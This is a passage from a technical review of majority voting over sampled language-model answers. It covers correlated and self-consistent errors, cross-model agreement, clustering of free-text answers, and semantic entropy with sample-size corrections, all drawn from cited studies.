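| GPT-4.1 mini told to reason, AIME | 37.5% | 72.6% (70.3% to 81.3%) | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, AIME | 16.3% | 78.1% (73.3% to 81.1%) | 2.5 |

Preferences for particular wrong answers reproduce 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. A simulation that spreads wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduces only 34% to 55%, which leaves much of the wrong consensus unexplained by chance.

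Zhang and colleagues also collected new samples from five open-weight models (three Qwen and two Gemma), using one prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and four runs of 32 samples per question. In these samples, preferences reproduced essentially all of the agreement in all ten combinations of model and test, from 100.1% to 105.6%. The figures exceed 100% because a preference estimated from only 96 votes looks more concentrated than it is. When the researchers applied the same method to simulated data with independent samples, it overshot by nearly the same amount.

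This is expected because, although the paper describes samples drawn at a given temperature as correlated, separate requests with the same prompt and settings have no access to each other's answers. Four of the five open models were right on under 6% of AIME samples. Similar models do far better when they reason at length, so those results come from models working well below their best. The fifth, Qwen3.5-122B, was right 22.2% of the time, within the range of the GPT-4.1 models, and preferences reproduced 104.1% of its agreement.

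#### Why the GPT-4.1 figures are lower

Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, so preferences can differ between runs of the same question. This happens in the necklace example, where pooling the two prompts would reproduce only 45/80, or 56%, of the agreement. The table offers some support for this explanation. GPT-4.1 mini without instructions to reason had the most runs per question, so its estimated preferences mix the most prompts, and it has the lowest figure on both tests.

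Comparing the winning answers from separate runs gives stronger evidence. For 353 questions, the researchers paired two 50-sample runs of GPT-4.1 mini from different groups of participants. The two runs had different winning answers in 40% of pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME.

| Agreement share in one run | Other run has a different winner |
|---|---|
| GPQA, 28% to 72% | 64% |
| GPQA, 72% to 98% | 44% |
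| GPQA, 98% or more | 17% |
| AIME, 6% to 28% | 91% |
| AIME, 28% to 84% | 79% |
| AIME, 84% or more | 78% |

Chance can explain a change of winner when the vote is close, but when 49 of 50 samples agree, another 50 draws from the same distribution would almost never produce a different winner. The paired runs must often have come from different answer distributions, whether because of their prompts, their settings or how participants recorded the answers.

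Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by giving each simulated run its own preference and fitting the variation in preferences to the differences between real runs. The simulation produced 85% to 101% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 138% to 210% on AIME. Differences between runs are therefore large enough to account for the gap, but a simulation that overshoots this much on AIME is too crude to show that they do. The GPT-4.1 and open-weight experiments also used different models and different prompts. Sampling GPT-4.1 repeatedly with one fixed prompt would separate the two explanations.

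If the prompt causes wrong answers to agree, near-unanimous agreement may depend on how the user phrased the question. Rephrasing the question could reveal this, but drawing more samples from the original prompt could not.

### Why repeated errors persist in better models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the most extreme preferences. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. This definition is strict, since even an answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample appears in all 15 only 46% of the time. An answer with a 50% chance, as on question C, does so about three times in 100,000.

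The researchers counted these errors in nine models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' mistakes.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi's experiments compared Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong samples agree, typically by 13 percentage points. The chance also rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when only problems where both modes gave at least two wrong samples were counted, so the increase was not just due to the two modes failing on different problems.

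The earlier ten-step necklace example suggests why. When the model gets each of the other nine steps right 90% of the time, the answer 120 makes up 26% of all wrong answers. When it gets each of them right 99% of the time but makes the necklace mistake just as often, 120 makes up 85%, because fewer mistakes in the other steps lead to different wrong answers.

This need not make voting worse overall. In Althoubi's experiments, reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether reasoning was on or off.

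#### What error detectors miss

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared a set of only self-consistent errors with an equally large set of only inconsistent ones, alongside the same number of right answers. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
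|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 65% to 86% | 46% to 63% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67% to 85% | 53% to 75% |
| Semantic entropy (how widely the samples spread over different meanings) | 82% to 92% | 36% to 54% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 86% to 96% | 75% to 86% |

Semantic entropy could hardly have done better on self-consistent errors, because their samples are unanimous by definition. These errors therefore get the lowest possible entropy, which a right answer can at most tie. With the same samples and the same grouping by meaning, the AUROC could not exceed 50%. The results for the other detectors are more informative because the definition does not guarantee that they fail. The classifier on internal activations still worked fairly well, which suggests that the activations contain some information about these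 errors that is missing from the model's answers.

The full distribution of votes also adds little to the winner's share. Zhang and colleagues replaced that share with the probability that two random samples agree, and the AUROC across all the GPT-4.1 runs was 76.9%, compared with 77.0% for the winner's share.

### A concrete cause: position in a long document

Samples can share a mistake because of the order in which the model reads its material. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) gave models a question and up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and asked which document it was. They drew eight samples at a temperature of 1.0. When the right document came last of 30, in nearly 60% of cases none of the eight samples identified it. In one example, seven of eight samples took their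 answer from the first document when the right one was at the end.

The model's preference for certain positions in the input explains these errors without any dependence between samples. The documents are in the same order for every sample, so the model favors the same positions each time. This also explains why going from 8 to 16 samples raised question-answering accuracy by less than a point and lowered accuracy at finding the right document. Byerly and Khashabi instead call the errors correlated and conclude that they break the independence assumption behind voting.

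Self-consistency clearly improved on greedy decoding in only 3 of 56 combinations of eight models and seven other long-document datasets. Most of these tests had open-ended answers, so GPT-4o picked the best of the eight responses in place of a vote, and its choices may account for some of the losses. QuALITY, the multiple-choice dataset, used an ordinary vote, and accuracy on it fell significantly for at least three of the eight models and rose significantly for none.

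Shuffling the documents before each sample might help, because the favoured position would then hold a different document each time and the wrong votes would be spread across different answers. Byerly and Khashabi suggest methods that take position into account when combining answers, but they did not test shuffling.

### Asking other models

If a preference belongs to one model, a different model may expose it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a confidence score. They measure how similar a model's answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers of a group of models, and define

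$$\text{total uncertainty}=\underbrace{(1-s_{\text{within}})}_{\text{disagreement with itself}}+\underbrace{(s_{\text{within}}-s_{\text{across}})}_{\text{extra disagreement with the group}}=1-s_{\text{across}}.$$

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the first term is zero. The second term is large if the other models answer differently, and zero if they all make the same mistake.

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, the researchers compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. The combined score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 15 points on HotpotQA, 14 on questions asked in conversation and 13 on German-to-English translation. Among the 5% of answers with the most agreement within a model, wrong answers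 had significantly more disagreement across models than right ones.

The method also helped with larger models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are useful gains, but 58% is still just a little better than chance.

Gains were smaller on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the method has trouble with tasks such as summarisation, where models can give different answers that are all acceptable. It also helped selective answering less than the AUROC figures might suggest. Rejecting the least certain 20% of answers raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 69.2%, but lowered it on GSM8K from 54.8% to 54.2%.

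Tan and colleagues gave the original model's answer to a second model, trained a classifier on the second model's internal activations, and combined it with the classifier for the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 82.5% to about 84%, and Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 87.9%. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the original model's activations. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a second model with more knowledge.

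### How often models share errors

How well one model can check another depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Picking wrong options at random would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Ding also found that models from different providers made some of the same confident errors.

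Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues left out questions that one of the models got right, which are the cases where a second model is most useful. For example, if a second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors and picks the same answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the errors and gives a different answer on the other 70%. Tan and colleagues' figure leaves out mistakes that the second model makes often but not every time.

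Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options attract almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 of its 38 models to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. Pairs still shared more errors than this estimate predicted. The excess was smaller for pairs whose writing had less structure in common, as measured by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

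Some shared answers that are marked wrong may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the study attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

#### Why a panel of models may not vote well

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. On three of the four tasks, the models judged how sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

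| Task | Vote of nine models | Best single model | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average correlation between two models' errors on MNLI was 0.391. For nine models, the formula for the effective number of samples gives $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or about 2.2, which is where the "two effective votes" come from. Using only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, so choosing models from different developers did not solve the problem. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

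The figure of two votes partly reflects shared difficulty, which the formula counts as correlation. That is why it gave a similar number for thousands of independent samples from one model. The predictions in the last column are probably too high, because they account for difficulty only by sorting questions into three groups. Within each group, they treat all questions with the same right answer as equally hard for a given model. Zhang and colleagues show that such averaging can be very misleading. GPT-4.1's vote on GPQA was wrong in 52% of runs, but a simulation with the same accuracy on every question predicted 0.6%. A simulation with a separate accuracy for each question predicted 46%.

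The comparison with the best single model does not depend on these predictions, but finding out which model is best requires an answer key. On MNLI, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the panel beat a model picked at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with 15 models. Their vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

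Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, show why adding more models may never remove the errors. In their account of two-option questions, each model has a hidden score that is partly shared with the other models and partly its own. The model is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. With enough models, the individual parts average out, but the shared part remains. If every model has accuracy $\alpha$ and every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the error rate of even the best way of combining them approaches

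$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

The researchers measured an average correlation of 0.55 on medical questions. With that correlation, a majority vote among models that are each right 75% of the time would still be wrong about 18% of the time, even with an unlimited number of models. That is only about a quarter fewer errors than one model makes.

Choosing models that make different mistakes can help a little. Unlike Kohli, Turkmen and colleagues found clearly higher correlations within a model family (about 0.7 to 0.8) than between families (about 0.4 to 0.5). On the medical questions, a group of five models chosen for the information each one added had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the best group chosen by accuracy alone.

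## Open-ended answers: deciding which answers count as the same

Correct responses can win a vote only if the software counts them as the same answer. This is almost automatic with whole numbers or option letters. In free text, correct answers differ from one another, as wrong ones do, because one meaning can be worded in many ways and some questions have several good answers. If only identical answers are grouped, every response may end up with one vote.

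### From formulas to paragraphs

The problem is mild in mathematics, where algebra software can confirm that answers such as $1/\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3/3$ are the same number. But the software has to compare answers in pairs, and 64 different-looking answers make 2,016 pairs. *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2025) warns that this checking can take as long as generating the responses.

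A similar test for sampled computer programs is to run them all on the same inputs and group those whose outputs match. Two programs that agree on those inputs may still differ on others.

Deciding whether two short factual answers match takes some judgement. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which name the same capital. A parser could strip the extra words here, but it could not easily determine whether "in the 1880s" matches "in 1889", since that depends on how precise an answer the question requires.

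When responses are paragraphs, there may be no clear fact about whether two of them match. Two summaries of a report, for example, can share a main point but differ in half of their details. Even lists can be hard to match. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) includes a question whose answer is a list of names. No two sampled lists are identical, although some names appear in many of them.

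### Ten wordings, three meanings

Suppose a model answers the question "Why does ice float on water?" ten times.

| Meaning | Responses |
|---|---|
| Ice is less dense (right) | "Ice is less dense than liquid water." "Because its density is lower." "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is lighter for its size." "Freezing spreads the molecules out, which lowers the density." "A block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water." |
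| Trapped air (wrong) | "It contains trapped air." "Tiny air bubbles hold it up." "Air gets caught inside and makes it buoyant." |
| Surface tension (wrong) | "Surface tension holds it up." "The skin on the water supports it." |

If only identical wording counts as a match, the ten samples are ten different answers with one vote each. A random tie-break then picks a correct one half of the time, the same as a single sample. Grouping the samples by meaning gives the correct answer 5 votes and the two wrong answers 3 and 2, so the correct answer wins and its share of the votes rises from 10% to 50%.

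#### How software groups the responses

Each group is a *semantic cluster*. Two responses usually belong to the same cluster if they entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A model trained to recognise entailment checks both directions. The software takes the responses one at a time, compares each with one response from each existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches.

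This test is strict. "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is lighter for its size" entails "Because its density is lower", but the checker may not count the shorter answer as entailing the longer one. If it splits the five right responses into groups of three and two, the larger group only ties with the trapped-air answer.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of clustering with a human annotator's groups, using 100 GPT-4o-mini responses per question. When the annotator put every response to a question in one group, the clustering still separated about 11% of the pairs of responses. When the annotator found several meanings, the clustering agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs.

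A false merge can do more damage. Suppose an eleventh response, "Trapped air makes ice less dense," resembles both of the larger clusters. If the software joins all responses connected by matches, this response combines the two into one cluster containing nine of the eleven responses. The agreement share is now 82%, and the returned response could give either explanation.

More samples create more chances for such a link. Suppose the checker wrongly matches 1% of pairs with different meanings, and its errors are independent. A cluster of five responses and a cluster of three form 15 cross-cluster pairs, so the chance of at least one false link is 14%. With ten times as many responses in each cluster, there are 1,500 pairs, and a false link is almost certain. Comparing each response with only one representative per cluster limits the harm, because a wrong match then misplaces one response.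 This growth in false links is a prediction from arithmetic, and McCabe and colleagues checked the clusters against human labels at only one sample size.

### Questions with several good answers

Even perfect clustering leaves a problem when a question has more than one right answer. McCabe and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to generate such questions, and 131 remained after a human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer. The example they gave the model, "Name a continent on Earth", has seven right answers, and one of the questions it generated asks for a piece by Beethoven and has hundreds.

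If a model is asked to name a continent and names each of the seven equally often, every response is correct, but the agreement share approaches only 14% as the number of samples grows. A rule that accepts only answers with high agreement would reject them all. The responses differ because the question has several correct answers, and the model may be certain that its answer is correct.

When a question has several right answers, the vote can also fail even though most samples are right, which cannot happen when there is only one right answer. Suppose a model gives each of seven right answers 10% of the time and one wrong answer 30% of the time. A single sample is right 70% of the time, but as samples are added, the vote settles on the wrong answer and its accuracy falls toward zero, because each right answer gets only about a tenth of the votes. Merging the seven right answers would fix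 this vote, but they mean different things, so a method that groups answers by meaning should keep them separate. Merging them would require a way to tell that all seven are correct.

### Asking a model to pick the most consistent response

Universal Self-Consistency, introduced by Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, puts all the sampled responses into one prompt, without clustering them, and asks the language model to select the most consistent one based on majority consensus. The model replies with the number of its choice. For the question about a list of names, the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

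With eight responses, Universal Self-Consistency performed about as well as ordinary voting on tasks where voting is possible. Using Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K and 37.4% on MATH, compared with 90.4% and 37.9% for voting. On TruthfulQA with free-text answers, where exact voting does not work, 67.7% of the answers it chose were truthful, compared with 62.9% of answers chosen at random. Shuffling the responses made little difference.

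The method depends on a model's ability to read many responses and judge which view is most common. It can handle only as many responses as fit in the prompt. It also doesn't report what share of the responses agree, so the user gets an answer without a confidence score.

### Comparing responses as vectors

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. Comparing the embeddings of two responses gives a degree of similarity instead of a yes-or-no judgment of whether they match.

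Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, get these numbers from the model that wrote the responses:

1. Add six special tokens to the end of each response. Training has already adjusted these tokens so that responses with the same final answer get similar vectors.
2. Average the model's internal vectors for the six tokens to get one vector per response.
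3. Calculate the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair of responses $i$ and $j$, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
4. Return the response with the highest score

$$w_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}e^{S_{ij}/0.5}.$$

The exponential gives close neighbours extra weight. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts more than three times as much as one with 0.3, so a response gains more from a few close matches than from a loose resemblance to all the other responses.

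With ten responses from Llama 3.1-8B, the method averaged 72.3% on six short-answer tests, compared with 72.2% for voting and 67.7% for Universal Self-Consistency. It added less than 1% to the running time.

A variant called Dynamic TopK first estimates the size of the largest group. For each $m$, it finds the response with the highest average similarity to its $m$ nearest neighbours. This average stays high while the neighbours all share one meaning and falls when $m$ is large enough to include a response with a different meaning. The method takes the value of $m$ just before the largest fall as its estimate.

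Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, use a separate embedding model to turn each response into a vector. Their method, which needs no extra training, groups the vectors by similarity, chooses the number of groups automatically, and returns the response nearest the centre of the largest group.

On MATH-500, with 256 responses per problem from Llama 3.1-8B, majority voting with exact counting scored 71.9%. Grouping embeddings of the final answers scored 69.2%, and grouping embeddings of the full responses scored 63.9%. Two solutions can reach the same answer by different reasoning, and the embedding of a full solution reflects both. Free text has no final answer to extract, so 63.9% is probably the best guide to how well embeddings would work on it.

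### What happens with more responses

Most of the curves that Ontalvilla and colleagues measured rise and then level off. With Qwen3-8B, embedding agreement raised accuracy on HumanEval's programming tasks from 83.5% with one response to 88.1% with 256. There are exceptions, and other methods have more of them. The table lists declines that the two teams measured.

| Method and test | Best result | With more responses |
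|---|---|---|
| Universal Self-Consistency, HumanEval (Ontalvilla and colleagues) | 70.0% with 8 | 67.5% with 128 |
| Universal Self-Consistency, MATH (Oh and Lee) | 30.9% with 10 | 29.5% with 20 |
| Embedding agreement, HumanEval, Llama 70B (Ontalvilla and colleagues) | 82.1% with 64 | 80.6% with 256 |
| Embedding agreement using the model's own vectors, MATH-500, Qwen3-8B (Ontalvilla and colleagues) | 87.5% with 64 | 86.2% with 256 |
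| Dynamic TopK, TruthfulQA, choice belongs to the largest group (Oh and Lee) | 93.6% with 5 | 87.6% with 20 |
| Dynamic TopK, TruthfulQA, choice is truthful (Oh and Lee) | 44.8% with 10 | 43.9% with 20 |

The evidence against sampling many responses is strongest for Universal Self-Consistency, because three teams found declines. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues saw its accuracy on GSM8K fall between 8 and 16 responses and its summaries of television episodes stop improving after five, though it kept improving on TruthfulQA and database queries. They suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and counts imperfectly. Oh and Lee's results support this. Between 10 and 20 responses, ordinary voting on MATH rose from 35.8% to 38.3% while Universal Self-Consistency fell, so the extra responses contained useful information that the model choosing among them failed to use.

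That failure differs from the one on question C, where the votes are counted correctly but the most common answer is wrong. A better way of comparing responses could help with miscounted votes, but on C it would only make the vote select the wrong answer more reliably.

The declines in embedding agreement are less convincing. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the drop for Llama 70B is two or three problems. With a different embedding model, accuracy on the same test was still 82.4% at 256 responses. The choice of embedding model seems to matter more than the number of samples.

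Dynamic TopK clearly gets worse at finding the largest group, but its truthfulness falls by less than one point, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 judged which group was largest, and 20 responses are harder to sort than ten. However, the basic version of Latent Self-Consistency still scored 93.5% under the same judge, so the problem seems to lie in how the Dynamic TopK variant estimates the group's size. Oh and Lee suggest that the boundaries between groups are less clear in open-ended answers.

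Another possible explanation is the method's arithmetic. Suppose responses with the same meaning have a similarity of 0.9 and all others have 0.3. If the largest group has five of ten responses, the average similarity falls by 0.12 when the first response from outside the group is included. If it has ten of 20, the average falls by only 0.06, because one response has less effect on an average of more values. Random differences among the closest neighbours may not shrink in the same way, so they can hide the group's boundary.

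### Semantic entropy

The methods above choose a response. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how uncertain the model seems to be. It starts from semantic clusters and calculates how widely the responses spread over them. If $n_c$ of the $K$ responses are in cluster $c$, the simplest version is

$$H=-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{K}\ln\frac{n_c}{K}.$$

If all the responses share one meaning, $H$ is zero. The ten explanations of floating ice have an entropy of 1.03. Without clustering, ten different strings would give 2.30, the highest value possible with ten responses.

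*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates the intended use with a question about the capital of Canada. The model answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. All four answers are wrong (the capital is Ottawa), and their spread is a useful warning. But the paper also notes that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers little even when they are uncertain. The entropy is then low and gives no warning, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

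#### Why the number of samples changes the score

With $K$ responses there can be at most $K$ clusters, so the entropy cannot exceed $\ln K$. That limit is 1.61 for five responses, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for 100.

The estimate is also too low on average well before it reaches the limit, because a small sample misses some meanings and exaggerates the share of those it contains. If a model gives 20 different answers equally often, the true entropy is 3.00. Ten responses contain about eight of those answers, and the estimate averages 2.01. With 100 responses, it averages 2.90.

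On a question with many rare answers, new meanings can keep appearing long after the vote has settled. This happens on Question C if the thinly spread 20% of its answers never repeat. The table uses the expected number of votes for each answer.

| Responses | Different answers | Entropy | Entropy divided by $\ln K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 22 | 1.63 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 202 | 2.09 | 0.30 |

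Dividing by $\ln K$, as *HalluScan* (2026) does, keeps the score between 0 and 1 but does not make scores from different numbers of responses comparable. On question C, the raw score rises with more responses while the divided score falls, although the model's behaviour stays the same. A threshold chosen for ten responses would therefore be wrong for 100 with either score. When every question gets the same number of responses, the division does not change how the questions rank.

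#### Correcting for unseen meanings

McCabe and colleagues borrow a solution from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. Meanings that appear only once are a sign that others remain unseen. If $k$ clusters appear among $K$ responses and $f_1$ of them contain one response, the Good–Turing method estimates the total number of meanings as

$$\hat S=\frac{kK}{K-f_1}.$$

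In a draw of ten from question C with 5, 3, 1 and 1 votes, there are four clusters and two of them have one response, so $\hat S=5$. The correction then multiplies each cluster's share by $k/\hat S=0.8$ to leave room for the missing meanings. With $q_c$ for the reduced share, the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H=-\sum_c\frac{q_c\ln q_c}{1-(1-q_c)^K}.$$

The denominator is the chance that a cluster of that size appears in the sample. Rare clusters are unlikely to appear, so those that do count for more, to represent similar ones that did not. For this draw, the correction raises the entropy from 1.17 to 1.45, still well below the 2.09 from 1,000 responses.

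The Good–Turing formula divides by zero when every response has its own cluster. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on how strongly the responses entail one another, and use the larger of the two when both exist.

Tests of the correction covered five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The reference for the true entropy was an estimate calculated from 100 responses that also took each response's probability into account. With ten responses, the corrected estimate was closer to this reference than the uncorrected one in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1-8B, the mean squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.68 to 0.80 on biomedical questions that often have several right answers. The reference is probably too low when there are many rare meanings. The correction can overshoot,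 as it did on a few questions where a very rare meaning appeared by chance among the first ten responses.

The corrected entropy also identified wrong answers better than the uncorrected one. Two estimates of the number of meanings did at least as well as the corrected entropy, so a count of meanings may be all a user needs. These comparisons all used ten responses, so they do not show how error detection changes with larger samples. McCabe and colleagues stress that all these scores measure variety in meaning and do not directly measure factual errors.

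#### When every response has its own cluster

Long responses are also difficult to cluster usefully, because each one can end up in its own cluster. If ten summaries fall into ten clusters, their entropy is $\ln 10$ whether they are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common. When this happens for every document, the scores are all the same and can't help find the bad summaries. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found signs of this even in answers of a few words. For Llama 3.1-8B on one set of questions, the correlation between average answer length and the number of clusters was 0.83.

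Their alternative skips the clusters and uses the similarity $f(i,j)$ between each pair of responses, including each response with itself:

$$U=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(i,j)}.$$

(The full formula divides the similarity by an adjustable scale, which worked best at 1.) A higher score means more uncertainty. For ten responses, $U$ is −3.21 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9, and −2.54 if every pair has a similarity of 0.1. Semantic entropy could be 2.30 in both cases.

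Averaged over five sets of questions, this raised AUROC from 79% to 83% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 80% to 84% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The improvement was larger on summaries, where the score's ability to pick out poor outputs for rejection rose from 0.37 to 0.64, on a scale where a random choice scores about 0 and an ideal one scores 1. Plain word overlap was the best measure of similarity for summaries, beating both embeddings and an entailment model.

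Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of responses for Llama 3.1-8B. Their score detected wrong answers better as they added responses, and at low temperatures the improvement levelled off at around ten. Byun and colleagues found a similar plateau for agreement on open-ended medical questions. So the measured declines on open-ended tasks are in choosing a response. The theory predicts that confidence scores will shift with sample size, but in these experiments they ranked answers no worse as the sample grew.

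### The most typical response need not be the best

Agreement is useful for a question with one right answer because correct responses share that answer. An essay, a summary or a plan can be better or worse in many ways, and the best one may be unusual. Suppose nine of ten plans for a building project leave out the permit application and the tenth includes it. The nine resemble one another more closely than they resemble the tenth, so any method based on agreement would tend to reject the only plan that works.

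Typical responses are still often better than unusual ones. On MATH-500, Ontalvilla and colleagues compared the response nearest the average of all 256 embeddings with the one farthest from it. For Llama 3.1-8B, the nearest was right 63.9% of the time and the farthest 30.0%, compared with 52.8% for a random choice. Avoiding outliers removes many bad responses but does not find the best one. On news summaries, embedding agreement improved ROUGE-1, a measure of the words a summary shares with a human-written reference, by less than one point. Universal Self-Consistency did worse than a random choice on the same summaries with Llama 3.1-8B, even with only four responses.

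Chen, Aksitov and colleagues measured how much a better choice among the sampled responses could improve results. With eight responses from PaLM 2-L, Universal Self-Consistency chose a truthful answer for 67.7% of TruthfulQA questions, but at least one of the eight was truthful for 93.8%. For summaries of government reports, its choices scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, while the best of the eight summaries scored 46.1. Asking the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the score to 42.4. Part of that gain may come from length, since longer summaries can share more words with the reference, but a measure based on meaning also rose slightly.

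Detecting the majority more reliably did not make the chosen answers more truthful on TruthfulQA. With ten responses, Latent Self-Consistency chose from the largest group 93.8% of the time and Universal Self-Consistency 79.2%, but their choices were truthful 43.8% and 45.8% of the time, respectively. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in the test can repeat it in different words across all ten responses, so the largest group can be wrong.
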